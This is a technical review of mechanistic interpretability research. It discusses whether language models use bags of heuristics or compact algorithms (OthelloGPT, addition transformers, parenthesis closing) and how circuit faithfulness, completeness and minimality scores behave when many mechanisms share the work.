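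*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) investigated how the network does this. The rule for moves to A4, mentioned earlier, comes from a single neuron, which marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is sometimes wrong, depending on whose discs are on B4 and C4, and later layers then correct the board. It doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. Linear probes also showed the network's estimate for a square rising and falling repeatedly over the first few layers, as it would if many unreliable rules contributed to it.

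Other neurons use the board state to work out which moves are legal. In total, 1,036 patterns of discs make some move legal, and the researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for one move almost perfectly. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75% of the patterns. But ablating one of them in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so each neuron matters little by itself. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by 15%. The researchers think those neurons even out the probabilities because the network learned from random play.

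The rules for updating the board support the title better than the pattern neurons do. These updating rules are heuristics in the full sense, since they are narrow and sometimes wrong. The pattern neurons are closer to an exact procedure written as a long list, because the 1,036 patterns together make up the rule for legal moves. The researchers' best guess was that the model uses a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out a succinct algorithm alongside it.

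OthelloGPT is a counterexample that weakens three of the explanations. It is about 300 times smaller than Llama3-8B, has one task and plays a game with fixed rules, but it still learned many local rules. So a small network, a single task and a closed domain are not enough to produce a compact algorithm.

### Do the rules amount to a model of the board?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the more common view, that the same network first updates an internal model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The experiments on its internal board described earlier support this view. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that the models learned very similar board features, and concluded that the models do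 infer the layout of the board.

These findings are compatible with the heuristics, because the findings concern what the network represents and the heuristics concern how it computes that representation. It is harder to settle whether the rules themselves count as an algorithm. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks. On parallel hardware, the loop that organises them disappears and only the checks remain. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a follow-up, fits this suggestion by defining each rule with a square, a direction and the number of discs to flip. Researchers can therefore write the rules down compactly, but the A4 neuron suggests that the network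 doesn't apply one template evenly across the board.

Another commenter doubted that a transformer of this shape could do much better. Each move's effect depends on the board before it, so the obvious method needs up to 60 updates in sequence, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't reuse its finished board from the previous move, because each layer can use only what the layers below it computed at earlier moves, which is a half-finished board. Given these limits, rules that are probably right and can be corrected later may be a good solution.

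The researchers had suggested instead that OthelloGPT is too large for its task and so has room to memorise rules. If so, a narrower network should learn something more compact, whereas if the problem is too few steps, only a deeper one should.

### Ordinary addition, one digit at a time

Small transformers that add ordinary numbers provide some evidence about depth. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer network with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, using one token per digit. There are 10 billion such problems and the network was trained on 1.8 million, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

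The addition model that Quirke and Barez studied handles each digit of the answer separately. For a middle digit, one head adds the two digits in that column without carries, another detects whether the next column to the right makes a carry or adds up to 9, and the last detects whether the column beyond that makes a carry. Ablating the head that adds the digits raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez think the MLP then looks up the answer from the 60 possible combinations of these results (10 × 3 × 2), but they didn't test this.

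The design fails on sums such as 445 + 555, where the first digit of the answer, 1,000, depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through two columns that each add up to 9. The heads attend no further than two columns to the right, so they miss the carry. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that loss would be high on such cases, then confirmed it. The failures resemble those of Mistral-7B and Gemma 2, which seem to use mainly the next column to the right.

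Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that two-layer networks learned three-digit addition perfectly and that one-layer networks did not. In the two-layer networks, the first layer adds the digits, attention in the second layer determines which columns receive a carry, and the final MLP adds the carried 1. Without that MLP, the networks still got at least 90% of digits right in sums with no carries, but at most 14% of the digits that needed a carry. Almost all the wrong answers for those digits were exactly 1 too low.

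Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, extended this to numbers of up to 15 digits and worked out how networks with two or three layers handle long carries. Each column gets one of three labels:

- 0 if its digits add up to 8 or less, so it can't produce a carry
- 1 if they add up to 10 or more, so it must
- U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9

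A column labeled U (uncertain) then takes the value of the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the labels from left to right are U, U and 1. Both U columns become 1, so the answer, 1,003, starts with 1.

The researchers trained 46 networks, 29 of which made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems. The 27 of these that could add all contained the same set of steps in a valid order, but in different heads, and some networks had more duplicates than others. The duplicates made the networks harder to analyse. In a network that could also subtract, the researchers' first map of the circuit preserved at most half of the network's accuracy on subtraction, because it left out heads that looked unimportant when ablated one at a time. Restoring about ten of these heads raised the figure to at least 94%.

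The researchers also tried adding heads to the one-layer network and training it on more problems with long carries, but neither lowered the final loss. The smallest network that did much better had two layers and three heads. The researchers give no figures for these attempts, but this is still the most direct evidence that depth matters. With too little depth, the network still learned one procedure with a missing step, rather than a bag of heuristics.

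Training data also affects whether a network learns one mechanism or many. Among random ten-digit problems, the longest chains of carries occur about three times in 10,000, so a network can reach a low loss while getting them wrong. Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of the training problems to make rare cases more common, but a language model's training text isn't adjusted this way.

The same networks are evidence that long training isn't necessary. They trained for about an hour, with new problems at every step, so they had no memorised answers to discard. They used weight decay, but other small networks have learned modular addition without it. Regularisation and long training can help a compact mechanism replace a memorised one, but neither seems to be required when the data makes memorising useless.

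### Several tasks in one network

If sharing a network between tasks breaks algorithms up, adding tasks to a small network should break up its algorithm. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained a transformer much like the one that adds modulo 113, but with two separate sets of tokens for the numbers, like words in two languages. Different versions learned addition, subtraction, both, or addition and a second task such as picking the larger number. They analysed 20 successful networks for each version. In every network, removing the Fourier directions they had identified lowered accuracy by at least 96 percentage points, so all of them still relied on the periodic mechanism.

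An extra task could even make the network more unified. When the network learned only addition, its internal vectors for the same answer in the two "languages" were unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015. When it also had to pick the larger number, the similarity rose to 0.843. Addition modulo 113 still works if the numbers are relabelled in certain ways, so addition alone doesn't require the two sets of tokens to line up. Picking the larger number depends on the order of the numbers, and only one way of matching the tokens preserves that order.

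Quirke and colleagues found similar sharing between addition and subtraction. They inserted 48 parts of a trained addition network into a larger network, then trained it on both operations. Afterwards, 88% of those parts served addition and 83% served subtraction problems with positive answers. Language models seem to share less. Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 neurons per layer most sensitive to each digit position in Llama 3 8B and found that addition and subtraction had only 9% to 20% in common. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Quirke and colleagues counted a whole MLP layer at one position as a single part, and thousands of neurons can serve two tasks more easily than a single neuron can.

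Training a small network on a few related tasks therefore doesn't make it replace a single algorithm with many mechanisms. This is weak evidence about language models, where arithmetic competes with thousands of unrelated tasks for the same weights. No experiment on a small network has reproduced those conditions.

### What the tokens and the training text contribute

A model can add digit by digit even when its tokens are whole numbers, which weakens the case for tokenisation as the explanation, though column addition does need separate digits. Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which both use whole-number tokens. When they copied the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, the model tended to answer 573. In Llama 3 8B, these swaps raised the probability of the expected mixed answer by 31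 percentage points for units, 23 for tens and 46 for hundreds. However, the groups are very large, and the problems had no carries.

The ingredients for this come partly from ordinary text. Fu and colleagues, whose April 2026 study found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in nearly every model's number embeddings, also tested what makes those waves usable. They trained transformers with 300 million weights on altered versions of the same text, then measured how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

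| Change to the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
| Context of two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other documents | 29 |
| Each number drawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

The waves were equally visible in every row. Information about which numbers appear near which words and near each other made them usable.

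Architecture and training method matter too. Two modern recurrent networks scored between 70 and 80. The LSTM scored near chance until the researchers added residual connections, which give it a counterpart to a transformer's residual stream. Its score then rose to 39 for the last digit and 85 for telling odd from even. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 72.

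Fu and colleagues also explain why the networks they trained on addition alone learned periodic features reliably only when numbers were split into several tokens. If each token holds three digits, each token of the answer is the sum of the matching input tokens and any carry, modulo 1,000, so the network has to learn modular addition. If each number fits in one token, the task doesn't require modular addition. With one optimiser, a network trained on single-token numbers generalised from one random start but not from another.

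The number base determines the periods of the learned features. Addition in base 15 produced features for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, while base 16 produced no such features. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that 10 and 15 each split into two factors with no common divisor greater than 1, whereas 16 doesn't. This explanation is incomplete, because knowing whether a number is odd or even is just as useful in base 16 as in base 10. Bases 9 and 14 would be a good further test.

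All these measurements concern embeddings, so they don't show whether a feature for even numbers serves an algorithm or a heuristic, or whether the model uses it at all. For example, probes can recover remainders after division by 3 almost perfectly from Llama-3-8B's embeddings, but Arora and colleagues found no clear neurons for these remainders when a closely related model does addition.

The layout of a problem can matter as much as its tokens. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) studied a small transformer that multiplies, with a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, the network stores the incoming carry and predicts the next digit. The stored carry is an explicit intermediate result, of a kind that studies of language models have often failed to find.

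### Faulty mechanisms that training leaves in place

Closing parentheses in computer code follows an exact rule, so it shows how a language model handles a closed task inside an open domain. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models dating from 2019 to 2023 on unfinished lines such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing parentheses. The models' vocabularies have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so each problem is a choice among four tokens. All seven models were nearly perfect when the answer was one or two.

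The researchers then applied the logit lens to each attention head, to see which of the four tokens its output favours. They counted a head as general if it was right at least 70% of the time for two or more of the four answers:

| Model | Three needed | Four needed | General heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 4 |
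| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 4 |

One head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost 100% of the time for all four answers, better than the whole model's average of 96%. It attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. Most other heads that did well were accurate for only one answer. Accuracy on one answer is weak evidence of any mechanism, because a head that always favours a single closing parenthesis gets a perfect score whenever exactly one is needed.

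A single neuron is limited because it writes a fixed vector, so it can push only in that direction or the opposite one. For example, a neuron in CodeLlama's layer 19 has a negative activation when one parenthesis is needed, which favours that token, and a positive activation when four are needed. The positive activation also favours three, so other components have to distinguish three from four. No neuron was accurate for more than two of the four answers.

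Rai and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both harder problems. Strengthening up to 60 heads did the same for every model except GPT-2 Small, which still failed when four were needed. In Pythia-6.9b, either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough. The method also raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%, but Llama3-8b's accuracy on addition rose only from 82% to 84%.

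This is strong evidence that the models contained a sound mechanism but gave it too little weight. The claim that faulty mechanisms outweigh it is less certain, because the experiment strengthened good heads but didn't remove bad ones. The prompts also came from one simple template, which the researchers say may exaggerate the benefit.

Model size explains little here, since GPT-2 XL did worse than the three smaller GPT-2 models when three parentheses were needed. In the modular addition network that grokked, weight decay removed the memorised answers once the algorithm worked, because they no longer reduced the loss. By contrast, a head that misleads a language model about parentheses may still reduce the loss on other text, so training would tend to keep it. If so, the number of tasks affects whether faulty mechanisms disappear more than whether a sound one forms.

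### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Network depth and training on rare cases are the explanations with the most direct evidence, because researchers changed them in addition networks and performance changed. Competition among thousands of tasks is the most plausible explanation for language models, but it has been tested the least.

A good experiment would start from the two-layer addition network of Quirke and colleagues, whose steps and difficult cases are known. Researchers would keep the number of addition problems fixed and mix in increasing amounts of ordinary text. In separate runs, they would vary the width, depth, weight decay, number of passes over the data and tokenisation, one at a time. They would test each network on long carries and check whether swapping one internal carry changes the digits that depend on it. If competition between tasks is the cause, the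 procedure should break into partial rules as the share of text grows, and a wider network should keep the single procedure at higher shares of text. Switching to whole-number tokens should break up the procedure even without any text if tokenisation is the cause.

Each combination of size and tokenisation would need many random starts, because with only one network per setting, researchers could mistake a difference between random starts for an effect of size or tokenisation. *Patterning* (2026) illustrates this with small transformers that learn to recognise properly nested parentheses. The training strings are either properly nested or have unequal numbers of left and right parentheses, so a network can classify them all perfectly by checking the nesting or by merely counting. Testing the network on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested, shows which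 method it learned. The study examines 30 networks with two or three layers, trained from five random starts and on three orderings of the data.

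## What do faithfulness and completeness scores show when many mechanisms share the work?

Researchers usually support a proposed circuit with a score, such as the average faithfulness of 0.96 for the arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B. Such a score is fairly easy to interpret when the mechanism is a chain of steps, because a circuit that lacks one step fails. It is much harder to interpret when many components each contribute a little to the answer, because a circuit can lack half of them and still produce the right answer.

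### Three criteria for a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model, a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and noted that these criteria also "point to remaining gaps" in their understanding.

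Let M be the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the empty circuit that remains after ablating every component. Let m measure performance, usually as the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. A common formula for faithfulness is

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A score of 1 means that the circuit performs like the full model, and 0 means that it performs like the empty circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the score can fall outside this range. It exceeds 1 if the circuit does better than the model, for instance because it leaves out components that lower the right answer's logit.

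Completeness requires that removing any subset K of the circuit's components affects the circuit and the full model alike. For every K, this difference should be small:

|m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)|

Here C∖K is the circuit without K. If the model has duplicates of K outside the circuit, removing K will harm the model less than the circuit. There are too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random ones, whole classes of heads, and subsets built one component at a time to make the difference as large as possible. Many later studies use a simpler test, removing the whole circuit from the model and measuring the damage.

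Minimality requires every component v in the circuit to matter in at least some situation. For each v, there should be a subset K of the other components for which this difference is large:

|m(C∖(K∪{v})) − m(C∖K)|

### Ten heuristics for one answer

Suppose that ten heuristics each add 1 to the correct answer's lead over its closest rival, and that the rest of the model favours the rival by 3.5. Any four heuristics are then enough for the right answer. A researcher proposes a circuit that contains five of them:

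| Measure | Full model | Five heuristics | Circuit's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of the right answer, with only two candidates | 99.8% | 82% | 82% |
| Lead, measured from the empty circuit's −3.5 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Lead over the rival | 6.5 | 1.5 | 23% |

Researchers have used versions of all four measures, so the same circuit could look perfect in one paper and poor in another.

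The circuit isn't unique either, because all 252 ways of choosing five heuristics out of ten score the same. It is also incomplete, because the model still gives the right answer without these five. If K contains two or more of the five, removing K from both the circuit and the full model makes the circuit fail while the model still succeeds. Only a circuit with all ten heuristics would be complete. A simpler test checks whether removing the circuit breaks the model, but a circuit needs seven heuristics to pass even that, although four are enough for full accuracy.

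Minimality works badly here. Judged by accuracy, all five heuristics pass because each becomes essential once one of the others is removed, even though any four are enough. All ten would pass too, because each becomes essential once six others are removed.

None of these conflicts would arise for a procedure with ten steps that each depend on the one before. All ten steps together would give the right answer, and removing any one would break both the circuit and the model.

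*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* uses toy models to illustrate other problems with the definitions. In one model, component A does the whole task, while two others always output +1 and −1 and cancel out. The circuit with all three components is faithful, complete and minimal, but so is the circuit with A alone. The circuit with A and +1 counts as incomplete, yet removing +1 makes it complete. This is because the completeness test includes the case where K is empty, so every unfaithful circuit is also incomplete. The test also never adds components to the circuit, which would be the obvious way to find out whether something is missing.

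### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyze incompleteness more systematically in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguishing three kinds of gate by how a component's inputs combine. In an AND gate, the component responds only if all its inputs are present; in an OR gate, any one input is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share.

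They work out that patching by noising finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but can miss those of OR gates, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits. Patching by denoising finds all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but can miss those of AND gates.

How much a method misses also depends on how it searches. A greedy search tests one edge (a connection between two components) at a time and leaves the unimportant ones ablated while it tests the rest. In the noising direction, it discards the first input of a two-input OR gate and then finds that the second is essential, so which input it keeps depends on the order of testing. Faster methods use gradients to estimate each edge's effect while all the other edges stay active, so they miss both inputs.

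The smallest faithful circuit therefore differs from the smallest complete one. A faithful circuit needs every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. A circuit that is complete in the simpler sense needs every input of the OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate, since removing that input disables the gate.

Chen, Yang and colleagues propose running both a noising search and a denoising search and combining the results. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. The two searches must return about the same number of edges, or many ADDER edges are mislabeled.

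The researchers tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, the average number of differences between two runs fell by about 90 with one search method, 22 with another and 5 with a third. The OR gates mostly joined IOI heads with the same known role, while the AND gates joined heads with different roles. This is decent evidence that the OR gates contain interchangeable parts.

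But faithfulness hardly changed, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better. Their theory predicts this result for most search methods, because if one input of an OR gate is enough for full faithfulness, adding the others can't raise the score.

The ten heuristics fit this scheme only when the researcher measures the lead. They then form an ADDER gate, and noising and denoising both detect each heuristic's contribution of 1, unless the threshold for keeping an edge is above 1. When the researcher measures accuracy, the gate becomes "at least four of ten", which is neither AND nor OR. The answer stays right when one heuristic is removed, because nine remain, and stays wrong when one is restored alone. Testing the heuristics singly would therefore miss all ten in both directions. A greedy search would keep four of them when noising and seven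 when denoising, so the combined method would label heuristics differently even though they do the same thing.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria for a good circuit into three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the model as the reverse.
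- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr models, small transformers compiled from a program instead of trained. The other four came from trained transformers. These include the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

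| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2, the only full language model in the set, did worst. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the greater-than circuit's without noticeably reducing their faithfulness. Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they capture something important.

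The failed independence tests are the most relevant results for shared mechanisms. They show that components outside the circuit still carry information about the task, as we would expect if the researchers had found only some of the mechanisms. The passes are weaker evidence, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no significant problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss real problems.

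They also found a problem with judging a circuit by the damage from removing it. When they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing every edge in the model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. The extra damage may occur because the model contains components that lower the right answer's score, and removing only the circuit leaves them in place.

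### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's average lead for the right name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows how much that figure depends on the method. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised it considerably. Ablating edges only at the token positions the circuit specifies gave a median score well above 100%, although this method best matches the original hypothesis. Ablating at every position lowered the score. Using activations from another prompt instead of an average also lowered it, at least when whole components were ablated.

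The score also depends on whether we average the leads before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's lead is 2 on both. Averaging the leads first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and the other order gives their circuit much higher scores.

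Scores for single prompts varied widely, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. A few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's lead is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Components that compensate after an ablation can distort the scores further.

Some of this sensitivity arises because different ablations test different tasks under the same name. Under zero ablation, the IOI circuit must include whatever tells the model that a name comes next, but under mean ablation over similar sentences it only has to choose the name. The same problem affects circuits that researchers treat as known. One Tracr model calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far, and one of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so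 that edge matters under zero ablation but not when the replacement activations come from another prompt. Three automatic search methods seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit as to search for it.

### Two accurate circuits that share 4% of their edges

In the example with ten heuristics, two circuits that share no parts could both be fully accurate. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such pairs in GPT-2. After finding one circuit for IOI, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. They zero-ablated everything outside each circuit and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would give 50%.

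| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits had only 96 edges in common, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. A set of 20 such circuits had 11 edges in common. On eight other tasks, the overlaps were between 5% and 11%.

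Chen, Jin and colleagues prove that such pairs should exist under mild assumptions. If each edge adds a small vector to the output, there are so many possible subsets that many of them have nearly the same sum. Small differences between the sums don't change the answer as long as the right name has a clear lead.

This is strong evidence that a faithful circuit needn't be the only one. The evidence is weaker for the paper's further claim that several such circuits are already active in normal operation. Removing circuit A leaves 93% of circuit B's edges in place, yet the model does no better than guessing. So B, unlike the second set of five heuristics, isn't an independent duplicate that can do the job without A. A search over roughly 32,000 edges may also find a combination that works in isolation but that the model never uses in that form.

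The choice of measure also affects how much circuits for the same task can differ, because fewer circuits can meet a stricter requirement. With another search method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token.

Benchmarks for circuit discovery don't yet account for these findings. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe two main kinds in use in 2026. One kind, which includes benchmarks based on Tracr, rewards a method for recovering a single known circuit. The other, which includes the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) from 2025, rewards high performance with as few components as possible. Both work well if a task has one compact mechanism. But if a benchmark of the second kind measured accuracy, a method that found only four of the ten heuristics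 could score higher than one that found all ten.

### Circuits that vary between prompts

A score for a whole set of prompts can also hide differences among them. Suppose a heuristic adds 1 to the right answer's lead on 2% of prompts and does nothing on the rest. Its average effect is 0.02, so it ranks below a component that adds 0.05 on every prompt. A circuit that keeps only the highest-ranking components may leave out the heuristic, even though the model depends on it on those prompts.

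Rai, Geva and Yao tested the opposite risk, that one circuit might combine several mechanisms. They used addition and a task called entity binding, in which the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and then has to say what box D contains. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they searched for circuits using each task alone and an equal mixture of the two, and kept 5% of the model's edges each time:

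| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other's task, so the two tasks rely on largely different edges. But the third circuit scores at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. High faithfulness therefore can't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

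Some evidence suggests that addition itself divides in this way. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) gave Gemma-2-2b sums of numbers with one to eight digits and measured the importance of each attention head by denoising. Different heads mattered when both numbers had the same number of digits, when only one had a single digit, and in all other cases. They conclude that the model switches between algorithms. That goes beyond their evidence, because a single procedure could use different heads to find digits in different places. They also patched only attention heads, whereas most of the arithmetic in the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied happens in MLP layers.

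Rai, Geva and Yao used a more direct test. They wrote several variants of each task, found a circuit for each variant and measured whether it was also faithful on another variant. Across four tasks and three models, both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs of variants, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For addition, which they tested only in Llama, both transferred in three pairs and only one did in the other two. The addition results suggest that Llama uses many of the same components for different variants of the task, at least at the level of attention heads and whole MLP layers.

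The researchers then tried to find such divisions without knowing the variants. They recorded which edges mattered for each prompt, grouped prompts with similar edges, and searched for a circuit in each group. This separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In four of those pairs, the new circuits clearly covered different variants, while random groups of prompts showed a division in two pairs. For the other pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

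Putting each prompt in a single group also works poorly for a bag of heuristics, because it can't separate rules that apply to overlapping sets of prompts. For example, 226 − 68 shares the rule "the answer is between 150 and 180" with one set of problems and the rule "the second number ends in 8" with another.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied individual prompts on a larger scale, using five models and six tasks, including addition. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the prompts. This circuit included a median of 89% of the components selected for each prompt when the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but only 4% when they were individual neurons.

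Attention heads and MLP layers may recur so often because they are useful for everything. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and layers lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29 points. Addition was a partial exception, because the heads and layers that belonged to its circuit but not to another task's accounted for 95% of its accuracy, and ablating them lowered accuracy on the other tasks by an average of only 25%.

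A bag of heuristics would produce low overlap between prompts. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 matters for about 9% of subtraction problems, so a circuit limited to components that matter for at least half the problems would exclude it. But overlap was also low for tasks without any known bag of heuristics, and some of the variation may come from estimation error. Two estimation methods produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by 23%, less than the 56% overlap between circuits that one of the methods produced for different tasks.

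Averaging over token positions causes similar errors. If an edge raises the right answer's score at one position and lowers it at another, the two effects can cancel out and the edge looks unimportant. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors for IOI in GPT-2 small. Each error changed about 17% of the edges in the top 1%, while using a different sample of prompts changed about 4%.

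They therefore score each edge separately at each position. If prompts differ in length, a language model first divides them into matching parts, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject of a sentence. On the greater-than task, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were as faithful. Scoring by position is useful for arithmetic because the model does different computations at the operands and at the "=" sign.

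### The arithmetic circuit's score of 0.96

Nikankin and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.96 for their arithmetic circuits, which means that on the prompts they tested, the model needed little problem-specific information from outside the circuit to give the right answer a high logit. Since six attention heads are enough for three of the four operations, this score rules out any account in which most of the heads are essential.

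But the score isn't evidence for heuristics over an algorithm, because the circuit contains whole MLP layers and would score just as well if those layers carried out column subtraction. The evidence for heuristics comes from the later work with individual neurons, including the finding that 200 per layer are enough for high faithfulness. Even that finding could hide rules that matter for few problems, since the average would still be 0.96 if the score were perfect on 24 of 25 prompts and zero on the other.

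The score is also a ratio of logits, not the share of answers that are correct. When the highest logit is 25, a score of 0.96 means the right answer's logit is 24, one point below a wrong answer's.

Using only correctly answered prompts makes sense for studying how the model succeeds, but the score can't show whether the circuit explains the model's mistakes. The circuit could omit a component that causes errors without becoming less faithful. This selection excludes only 3% of additions and 4% of subtractions for Llama3-8B, but 96% of subtractions for Pythia-6.9B. Some of the few subtractions Pythia-6.9B gets right may also be lucky guesses.

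A better test of completeness would remove larger and larger groups of heuristic neurons from both the circuit and the full model, and record how far the right answer leads the alternatives on every prompt. If the circuit is missing important heuristics, the full model should keep answering correctly after the circuit starts to fail.

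## How can the work of hundreds of heuristics be summarised?

Nikankin and colleagues traced each arithmetic operation in Llama3-8B to 3,200 neurons. Even a complete list of the important neurons wouldn't explain how the model subtracts. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons are enough to make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, but they acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

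A good summary should be shorter than the list of parts and let readers predict both the model's outputs on inputs the summary's author never examined and the effects of changing something inside the model. It should also come with a measure of what it leaves out. These aims conflict. "Llama3-8B adds the two numbers" is very short and correctly predicts 97% of the model's additions up to 300, but nobody could use it to predict the effect of ablating a neuron in layer 24. A table of all 3,200 activations for every pair of numbers would support far more detailed predictions but have about 290 million entries.

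### Families of rules

Sorting neurons into families, such as range rules and modulo rules, reduces the list to a few lines, but the labels don't show how well each neuron fits. About 4,100 of the subtraction problems that Nikankin and colleagues used have a result between 150 and 180. With their threshold of 0.6, a neuron could be labelled as a rule for that range even if 1,600 of its 4,100 highest scores were on other problems. The label wouldn't show whether the neuron has a second function on those problems or causes mistakes.

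A direct way to measure this loss is to replace each neuron's activation with the one its labels predict, then count how many answers stay correct. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a similar test in GPT-J, and their formulas for the neurons' inputs preserved about 75% of the performance. Ablating the labelled neurons is a weaker test, because removing a neuron that only loosely fits its rule also hurts performance.

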